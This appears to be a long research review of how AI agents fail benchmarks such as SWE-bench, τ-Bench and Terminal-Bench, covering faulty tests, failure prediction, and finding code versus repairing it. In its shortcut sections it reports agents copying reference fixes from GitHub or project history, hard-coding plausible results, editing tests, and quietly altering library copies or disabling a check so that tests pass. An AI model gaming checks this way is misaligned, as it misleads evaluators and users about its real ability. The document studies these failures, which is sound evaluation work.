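The monitor may also have flagged runs as much for how hard the task looked as for what the agent did. The researchers reject this explanation because the monitor flagged only 2% to 3% of the early partial traces from successful runs. But successful runs come disproportionately from easy tasks, so a monitor that flagged hard-looking tasks would also rarely flag successful runs. A better check is to compare successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

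*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a predictor assigns a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the paper's example, an agent tries two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates, without reading any traces, scores 0.9 across all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every run of that task the same risk.

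When the task and model were held fixed, early monitors scored only about 0.50 to 0.55. In one set of Llama 3 runs, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Stronger models' failures were also harder to predict. Among 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and no better than chance for the two strongest.

If a typical run has made its decisive error by step 7, we might expect good and bad runs to differ more clearly by step 10. The early-error view could still be right despite the weak signal, because many decisive errors may be silent, like the one in the `cd` run. Most of the predictors also relied on simple features such as error messages and repetition, and a careful reader might do better. But the signal would be just as weak if most runs could still either succeed or fail at step 10.

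### Testing the view

The first mistake comes earlier in some kinds of task than in others. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the median first mistake came at step 7, the same as the median for decisive errors in *Failure as a Process*. In software repair it came at step 14, and the median failed run there had only 23 steps. Some of this difference may come from Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake, which excluded reading, because agents usually read a lot of code before they change anything.

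The evidence suggests that errors spread but doesn't prove it. In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was thus 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. But errors would also cluster if some runs were too hard for the agents. Suppose that agents get 2% of steps wrong in 19 runs out of 20 and 50% in the other, with each step in a run independent of the last. Across runs of equal length, about 3% of steps would be wrong after a correct step and 29% after a wrong one, even though no error had caused another.

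Rahman and colleagues also had a judge decide whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This is more direct evidence that errors spread, but it depends on the judge's ability to recognize causes, and 39% is still a large share so late in a run. Wang and colleagues likewise found that 34 of their 95 failed runs had a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

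The sample in *Failure as a Process* may also underrepresent some kinds of failure. Running the 21 combinations on Terminal-Bench's 240 tasks should have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of these timed out, crashed or otherwise failed to finish. The researchers kept only the 89 tasks with a nearly complete set of runs. These tasks were missing 4% of their runs, compared with about 35% for the 151 dropped tasks. The dropped tasks were probably slower or harder to run, and agents may fail at them differently, for instance by running out of time after a long series of reasonable steps. The 89 remaining tasks include easy, medium and hard ones, but this doesn't make up for the missing timeouts.

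The most serious problem is that the annotators assigned a decisive error to every failed run. People who know that a run failed and have to name the step that decided it will find one, even if the failure built up from several weak decisions. Rahman and colleagues' annotators could answer that there was no mistake. They marked a step as wrong only if it led away from a solution and was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. By this rule, the `cd` step might not count, since a successful `cd` also prints nothing.

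About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no identifiable first mistake, with rates of 43% for terminal work and 50% for software repair. Both studies used the *CodeTracer* traces, so their disagreement probably comes more from the labelling rules than from the agents. Even under the stricter rule, more than half of the failed runs had a first mistake, so the early-error view could still explain a substantial share of failures.

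Rahman and colleagues describe the other runs as diffuse failures that build up gradually. But if annotators find no wrong step in a failed run, the agent may have done the task correctly and the test may have been wrong. None of the nine causes in *Failure as a Process* covers this case, so some of the decisive errors it identifies may come from runs that should have passed.

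## The view that the test is often at fault

If the test in the calendar run was faulty, there was no failure for a missing ability or an early error to explain.

Tests can also make the opposite mistake and pass an agent that hasn't done the task. Researchers who study only the runs marked as failures will then miss this one.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people draw three conclusions from a benchmark score, and that they need traces to check each of them:

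- **From the score to the agent's ability.** CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. It accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which lowered the measured accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.
- **From ability to real use.** Web agents often get stuck on pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A model may improve in other ways and still be of little use on sites that have them.
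- **From ability to safe use.** In customer-service tests, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish this from a harmless failure.

### Faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy and make changes in a booking database. The benchmark covers neither software repair nor websites, so its rate of faults is no guide to the rate in benchmarks that cover them, but researchers could use the same approach on any benchmark.

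The researchers used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used these patterns to help write instructions for two LLM judges. The judges saw the prompt, the trace, the agent's submission and the stored answer, but not the score. They then decided whether the run should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

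They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to make a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

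The study measured success by pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. If the agent made n attempts and succeeded in c of them, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time.

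When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always failed would have raised the score about as much, whether or not the tasks were faulty. The finding that the tasks were faulty therefore depends on the check by hand, not on the rise in score. A team at Amazon had independently found faults in 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

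Based on the two averages, roughly 62% of the agents' shortfall from a perfect score came from faulty tasks. The faults themselves may explain less than that, because an agent that failed a faulty task might have failed a corrected version too. To find out, researchers would have to repair the tasks and run the agents again.

Traces also revealed differences that the score did not. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer about four times as often.

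### Shortcuts and obstacles on other benchmarks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems on a larger scale. They collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They then analysed 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. For this they used Docent, a tool in which language models search traces for a described behaviour. The researchers checked a sample of the runs that Docent flagged, which tested whether the flags were correct but not how many cases it missed.

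In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible results into their code instead of computing them.

Other agents failed because of problems in the test environment. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable code library. Instructions could also conflict. AssistantBench told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer. A judge could easily label this an "instruction following" failure, though no agent could have obeyed both instructions.

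An obstacle in a failed run is not necessarily the cause of the failure. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run, including successful ones, had at least one failed tool call. Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

The most serious fault Kapoor and colleagues found was in a scaffold that came with τ-Bench. The scaffold's prompt included worked examples taken from the benchmark's tasks. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold from their results.

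### Faulty tests on SWE-bench

The best evidence of faulty tests in software benchmarks comes from audits by experienced engineers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

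In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name failed.

Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked behaviour that the description left out. In one of these, the original developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The task described only one bug, but the tests covered all three. The calendar test is a milder case, because the function in `event.py` had the same fault that the user described.

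OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes further faults in how the tests run rather than in what they check. Two tasks reject correct patches because of how their environment is set up, and others fail intermittently when an external website doesn't respond.

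METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found far fewer wrongly failed runs in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%), but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

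The two results are compatible. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged patches that the tests had rejected. An agent can still fail a faulty task through its own mistake. Maintainers also expect more than a working fix, so they may have turned down some patches that fixed the bug but were badly written. Finding out how many failures are the test's fault therefore requires checking the agents' patches as well as the tasks.

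A faulty test doesn't always stop an agent from passing, either. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or learned them in training. OpenAI found signs of such learning in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added this setting, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

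OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) has since revised all 731 public tasks. An LLM agent first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and a person reviewed its findings. This identified 161 suspect tasks. The researchers then ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in two scaffolds each. For every failed run, an LLM judge read the trace, the patch and the tests, and decided whether the model or the task was at fault. This identified another 39 suspect tasks.

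One of the suspect tasks was to find an application's name. Two agents followed the instructions and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed the ".app" ending. The revised instructions tell the agent to remove it.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspects. They rejected the allegations against 45 tasks. If they edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve it from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A final review of the whole benchmark led to many more changes:

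| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading set-up or container affects the result | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
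| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. That figure probably overstates how many tasks gave wrong results, because for 223 of the 480, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the harness from running tests unrelated to the task.

Of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed about four, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model tested, failed about 82. Opus must therefore have solved most of the tasks that Haiku failed, so faulty tests are unlikely to explain those failures. Faulty tests seem to explain a larger share of strong agents' failures, because strong agents fail few tasks for other reasons.

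However, the result for Opus 5 is probably somewhat inflated. Dan and colleagues used failures by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find suspect tasks, so they were more likely to notice faults that affected either of these models than faults that affected only others. Some of the revised instructions may also have made the tasks easier by spelling out details that agents previously had to work out.

### Passing with someone else's fix

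SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that developers fixed long ago, so the fix is often available to the agent. Some benchmark containers held the project's later history, including the reference patch. In other set-ups, agents could find the fix on the internet.

In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST described how its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reviewed agent traces from 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The centre used an LLM-based tool to look for shortcuts, and people confirmed the successful ones. They found two tasks that o3 had solved after reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in the project's history, but not at the fix for the bug it was working on. Successful shortcuts were rare, but attempts were more common. For example, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the harness restored them before grading.

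Shortcuts affected scores more on SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.3 and 3.7 points. Opus 4.6 had opened the reference patch directly in 4.7% of its runs, too few to account for the whole 6.9-point loss. The rest may be due to other information in the history or to chance differences between runs.

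Dan and colleagues saw a larger effect when an agent had access to the internet. The agent copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, but it solved only 237 of those once the researchers had blocked GitHub. The other 114, or about 16% of all tasks, had counted as successes, so a table of failures would have left them out. The 237 show that an agent may copy a solution even when it can write one itself.

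With the internet blocked, some agents couldn't download a fix, so they altered the stored copies of code libraries that the tests relied on. These changes didn't appear in their patches. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the environment before testing it, so that nothing else the agent changed carries over.

Model developers have run into the same problem. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes all four of its agent benchmarks as open to shortcuts, through leaked project history or web searches. The company removed the leaked history, and a judge and human reviewers who checked its runs found no significant amount of cheating. Outsiders can do such checks only if they have the traces. NIST notes that SWE-bench's published traces let others work out how much the leaked history had affected its leaderboard.

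### Passing with a poor solution

An agent can also pass with a faulty patch if the tests don't detect the fault. In the NIST review, o4-mini passed five tasks with code that fit the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real fix. In one task, it was supposed to fix a bug that triggered an internal check, but it disabled the check instead.

METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks to find out how often patches that pass the tests fall short of what projects accept. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted them all. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

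Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, problems that better tests could have caught. They rejected others that fixed the bug but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

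Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, studied how agents reached a passing patch in 1,136 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They classed 10.7% of these runs as "lucky passes", in which the agent succeeded through a poor process.

Their program first labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges several successful runs of a task into a branching map of known solutions, leaving out the run it is scoring. A run gets a higher score if it covers more of this map and moves in an orderly way from exploring to editing to checking. Repeated failed attempts and backtracking lower the score. Successful runs with fewer than 47 points out of 100 count as lucky, and Sahoo and colleagues sorted these into five types:

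| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34% |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 34% |
| Short run with no checking | 19 | 16% |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 12% |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4% |

The share of passes that counted as lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes counted as lucky. Ranking the models by process instead of pass rate moved GPT-4o from eighth place to third, though this may partly reflect which tasks it solved.

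"Lucky" is a misleading name for some of these runs, since an agent may have taken a valid but unusual approach, and one that tries repeatedly until the tests pass may be inefficient but reliable. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test whether lucky passes were less likely to succeed again. Partial fixes are the most relevant of the five types to faulty tests, but the program identifies them by comparing runs with the map, which doesn't prove that the patch is wrong.

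The 10.7% figure also depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Sahoo and colleagues chose 47 because a similar value best separated successes from failures in a pilot study, but the pilot used a different scoring formula from the one that decides which runs are lucky. Human annotators confirmed that the labels for individual steps were reliable, but that doesn't validate the judgement that a whole run was lucky.

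### Whether reading traces is the right remedy

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that benchmark makers should simply write better tests. They accept that a perfect benchmark wouldn't need this kind of checking, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports them. Three experts reviewed each candidate task, and OpenAI later found faults in dozens of the tasks they kept.

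But the objection is partly right. Dan and colleagues found most of their suspect tasks by comparing instructions with tests and reference patches, not by reading traces. Blocking internet access and grading patches in a fresh environment also prevent many shortcuts, and neither requires reading traces. Traces are most useful for finding faults that benchmark makers didn't think to look for.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if its environment changed slightly. This is their reply to those who might say that only outcomes matter and that finding a shortcut shows a kind of ability. About a third of the 351 successes with copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro turned into failures when the agents lost access to GitHub. A developer fixing a new bug has no finished solution to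 copy, so the lower score, without GitHub access, is the better guide to how useful the agent would be.

A more practical objection is that reading traces on a large scale requires LLM judges, which can make mistakes of their own and need checking in turn. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a trace is much easier than completing the task, and that a close reading of a few traces is worth more than additional runs. Their own results on τ-Bench Airline are less reassuring. The table compares three other sets of verdicts with the researchers' own list of 25 faulty tasks, with kappa calculated from their counts:

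| Checker | Tasks called faulty | Also on the researchers' list | Agreement on all 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% | 0.44 |

The judges missed few of the faulty tasks, but they also flagged many sound ones as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. The judges are therefore useful for listing possibly faulty tasks for people to check. Checking is manageable with 50 tasks, but it took hundreds of hours for SWE-Bench Pro. Even the two teams of people who checked τ-Bench Airline disagreed about nine tasks.

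## Whether software agents fail at finding the code or at repairing it

To fix a bug, an agent has to find the code responsible, which researchers call localization, and then change it correctly. Developers want to know which part goes wrong more often, because better search tools would help an agent find code but not repair it. Comparing the agent's steps with the reference patch can partly answer this. When capable agents fail on SWE-bench Verified, they have usually reached the right file but written a bad fix. This result changes with the benchmark, the model, the scaffold and what counts as the right place.

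### Comparing a run with the reference patch

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJEVAL*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, divide a run into three stages: opening files, reading functions and editing functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They take the correct answer for each stage from the reference patch. The agent should open the files that the patch changes, and should read and edit the functions that it changes. They then calculate two measures for each stage:

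precision = correct items the agent reached / all items the agent reached

recall = correct items the agent reached / all correct items

Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent opens four files, including that one, and reads ten functions, including those two. It then edits one of the two and an unrelated function.

| Stage | Items the agent reached | Correct items reached | Precision | Recall |
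|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening files | 4 | 1 of 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Reading functions | 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Editing functions | 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the run fails, the program checks recall at each stage in order and stops at the first value below 0.5. This sorts failed runs into four groups:

- Missed file: recall for files is below 0.5.
- Missed function: the agent opened enough of the right files, but recall for reading is below 0.5.
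- Misplaced edit: the agent read enough of the right functions, but recall for editing is below 0.5.
- Wrong repair: recall is at least 0.5 at every stage.

The run in the example counts as a wrong repair, even though the agent left one of the two functions unchanged.

Precision, the share of the functions an agent looked at that the reference patch changed, doesn't affect the grouping. Agents looked at about 22 times as many functions as the reference patches changed, but this had little to do with whether they succeeded. Reading unnecessary code costs money but doesn't necessarily spoil the fix, whereas an agent that misses the faulty code will usually fail.

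### Results on two benchmarks

Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 runs by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of failed runs in the SWE-agent scaffold that fell into each category.

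| Benchmark | Model | Missed file | Missed function | Misplaced edit | Wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B | 17.7 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 64.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | 25.7 | 9.4 | 27.3 | 37.6 |
| PolyBench | GPT-5 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
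| PolyBench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| PolyBench | Qwen3-235B | 38.3 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| PolyBench | Qwen3-32B | 61.4 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 12.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, wrong repairs made up 65% to 69% of failures for the five most capable models. GPT-5's share was about 68% in all three scaffolds. On PolyBench, the same model in the same scaffold failed to read the right functions more often than it failed to repair them.

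Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since code in several languages may be harder to navigate. But part of it may come from the measurement. The program has to identify which functions appear in the text the agent saw. When the agent views only a fragment of a file, the program may have to fall back on simple pattern matching, which can miss functions. Because the program stops at the first stage with low recall, missing a function can make it classify a wrong repair as a failure to find the code.

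On SWE-bench, missed functions made up 10.7% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's failures in SWE-agent but 40.3% in LiveSWEAgent, where agents read code only through shell commands. The model may have read less of the right code in LiveSWEAgent, or the program used to detect what it read may have recognized less of it.

### Two versions, two diagnoses of GPT-5

The first version of *TRAJEVAL* concluded in its abstract that GPT-5 "locates relevant code but targets edits incorrectly", meaning that it finds the right functions but then edits others. In the revised version, misplaced edits account for only 21% of GPT-5's failures when it runs in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

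Both versions analyse 16,758 runs, so the difference comes from the analysis. The first version had categories for failures in searching, reading and choosing where to edit, but none for editing the right functions badly. The revised version puts most of GPT-5's failures in that missing category.

The first version also didn't count how many failures were of each kind. It based its diagnosis on a logistic regression that predicted success from the six precision and recall figures. For GPT-5, recall for editing had by far the largest coefficient (2.13, against 0.87 for files and 0.45 for reading), so Kim and colleagues inferred that GPT-5 failed mainly between finding the code and changing it.

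A large coefficient doesn't support that inference. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks and solves 100, and edits the wrong functions in 20 of the failures and none of the successes. The regression would give editing the wrong functions a large weight because it always accompanied failure, even though the agent edited the right functions in the other 80 failures.

The first version illustrated its diagnosis with a Django task in which GPT-5 opened and read all the right code but had an editing recall of only 0.33. GPT-5 did misplace its edit, but one example can't show that such failures are typical. The program's count of functions was also evidently not exact, because the reference patch reportedly changed four functions, and recall over four functions can only be a multiple of 0.25.

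### What counts as having found the code

The revised version is more convincing because it counts the failures, but its wrong-repair group is too broad. Suppose the reference patch for the calendar bug corrects both duration functions, one in `export.py` and one in `event.py`. The agent opened, read and edited only the one in `export.py`, so its recall is 0.5 at every stage. The run would count as a wrong repair, even though the agent never opened `event.py`.

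In about one in eight of its failures, GPT-5 had probably found some but not all of the files it needed. When Kim and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.7, the share of failures attributed to missed files rose from 6.7% to 18.4%, and the share attributed to wrong repairs fell from 68.1% to 55.8%.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the 914 wrong-repair failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified into smaller categories. In 17.6% of them, the agent edited the wrong part of the right file, and in another 1.8% it made no edit to the right file with the editing tool. These labels seem to conflict with the definition of the wrong-repair group, which requires an agent to have edited at least half of the right functions. The smaller categories depend on the text of the edits, so some of these agents may have changed the wrong lines of the right function. Removing both categories would lower GPT-5's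 wrong-repair share from 68% to about 53%, but wrong repair would still be the largest group.

The reference patch shows which functions the developer changed, but not which ones the developer had to understand. An agent may edit the right function badly because it never read the code that calls that function. This would count as a wrong repair, even though the agent failed to find information it needed.

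Kim and colleagues also tested a broader definition that added the functions that call the changed code or that it calls, and the files containing them. Average recall for files fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and nearly all failures were then classified as missed files. Agents rarely open all of this related code even when they succeed, so the broader definition is too strict, though the narrow one is probably too lenient.

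### How the failures change with model size

Larger models also seem to fail mostly at repair, according to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold they had built. They had GPT-5.5 judge which stage went wrong first in each failed run, instead of using a recall cut-off. They gave it the bug report, the source files changed by the reference patch, the agent's patch and the end of the trace.

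The table covers the set-up with all the tools and a planning aid. It gives approximate numbers of runs out of 500, converted from the study's percentages of failed runs.

| Model | Solved | Wrong file | Wrong lines | Faulty patch | Inadequate checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 126 | 211 | 34 | 121 | 8 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 220 | 124 | 25 | 125 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 329 | 28 | 20 | 111 | 12 |
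| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 343 | 25 | 26 | 95 | 11 |

Faulty patches made up 32% of the failures of the smallest Nemotron model and 65% of those of the largest. The share rose because the number of runs that failed to find the file fell from 211 to 28, while the number of faulty patches hardly changed. The higher percentage therefore does not mean that larger models are worse at repair.

The larger models were better at both finding the code and repairing it. Assuming that every successful run found the right lines, the smallest model solved 49% of the tasks on which it found them, and the largest solved 73%. The improvement in repair may be greater than this, because the largest model also found the right lines on tasks where the smallest did not, and those tasks were probably harder.

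Three people split 50 of the judge's diagnoses between them, and each agreed with between 87.5% and 100% of those they checked. The sample was small, but separating file failures from the rest was fairly easy because the judge could compare the agent's patch with the list of correct files.

However, a model can fail at the file stage without being bad at searching. The smallest model ended 28% of all its runs without making any edit, and in some of those runs it may have been close to the right file when it stopped.

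The tools mattered too. When Fan and colleagues gave the Mistral model only a shell, its file failures rose from about 25 to about 113. It ended a third of its runs without making an edit, compared with 1.2% with the full set of tools. The model could evidently find most of the files with suitable tools.

### Coherence collapse

According to Kim and colleagues, the most common repair failure is "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the right code but keeps rewriting it without settling on a fix, or writes something close to the reference patch and later spoils it. They assign 39.7% of the 914 wrong-repair failures to this category and 33.0% to "semantic error", in which the agent mostly edits the right place but with the wrong logic.

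A program assigns these labels by comparing the agent's edits with the reference patch. It labels a run "near-correct corrupted" if the edits at some point matched over half of the lines that the reference patch deletes and over half of the words and symbols that it adds. This label covers 10.6% of the 914 runs. The other form of collapse, "confused thrashing", covers 29.1%. In these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but its edits matched much less of the reference patch.

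In one example of thrashing, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It rewrote the right section twice with the wrong logic. Its next two edits failed because the text it was trying to replace was no longer there. It then submitted a change to an unrelated file. The run apparently belongs to the wrong-repair group because the program counts edits that the agent later undid.

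That agent does seem confused, but the rule would give the same label to an agent that steadily built a different fix in three edits. Since thrashing makes up nearly three quarters of coherence collapse, the 39.7% is better read as the share of runs with repeated or spoiled edits than as the share in which the agent's reasoning broke down.

One author labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the program's labels, and the two sets matched closely, with a kappa of 0.80 for three broad categories. But the author used the program's definitions, so the agreement doesn't show that those definitions capture a loss of coherence. The three categories also combine wrong logic with edits in the wrong part of the file, which together make up about 51% of the failures, more than coherence collapse. Collapse is therefore the largest category only when the others are divided more finely. Even then, semantic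 errors were slightly more common than collapse for GPT-5 (34.2% against 33.3%) and on PolyBench (33.9% against 32.3%).

The best evidence for coherence collapse comes from five of the 97 near-correct runs, in which the agent at one point wrote the reference patch exactly, apart from spacing. Kim and colleagues recovered these intermediate patches and ran the full tests on them, and all passed.

In one of the five, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from adding a length check to text fields with no maximum length. It wrote the correct fix at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a line that set up another part of the field. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

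In these five runs, the agent found the code and wrote a working fix before making the decisive mistake. The failure therefore can't be explained by an inability to find or repair the code, or by an early error that spread. But these runs are only about 0.5% of the wrong-repair failures. Another 25 runs came close to the reference patch, though Kim and colleagues couldn't reliably test whether those intermediate patches worked.

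The label can also make a run sound closer to success than it was. In another example, GPT-5 was extending a feature of the plotting library matplotlib to a new type of figure. It first wrote the import line from the reference patch, which makes the new type available to the code. It then changed the line that uses the type, but added an error. This left only half of the fix correct, and the import does nothing unless the other line changes too. Kim and colleagues say the import alone would have been enough, but their own listing of the reference patch changes both lines.

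### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

Agents can also find the right file, understand the bug and still choose the wrong place to fix it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved. For twelve of these, the reference patch changed only two to eight lines in a single file. Human reviewers had estimated that each of the twelve would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes.

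Mehtiyev and Assunção read the runs of the best-performing agents on these tasks. The agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. They concluded that in ten of the twelve, the agent put its fix at the wrong level of the program or misjudged how much to change, typically fixing the symptom but not the cause. In the other two, one agent abandoned a correct fix, and one didn't know the right commands for the typesetting language TeX.

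The main example is a bug in matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's DPI (dots per inch) and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved a figure to reload it later, matplotlib saved the doubled value and doubled it again on reloading, so the DPI went from 200 to 400 to 800. The reference patch adds three lines to the function that prepares a figure for saving, so that it restores the original value first.

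The best agent found the file containing that function and understood that the DPI was doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle different kinds of display, whereas the developer had only stopped the program from saving the doubled value.

By Kim and colleagues' measures, this agent would have perfect recall for files and zero recall for editing, so the run couldn't count as a wrong repair. But the agent saw the problem and decided that the fix belonged elsewhere. That decision is as much a part of designing a repair as of finding the code. Similarly, in six of ten PolyBench runs that Kim and colleagues inspected, the agent read the right file repeatedly and then decided that the fix belonged in a neighbouring one.

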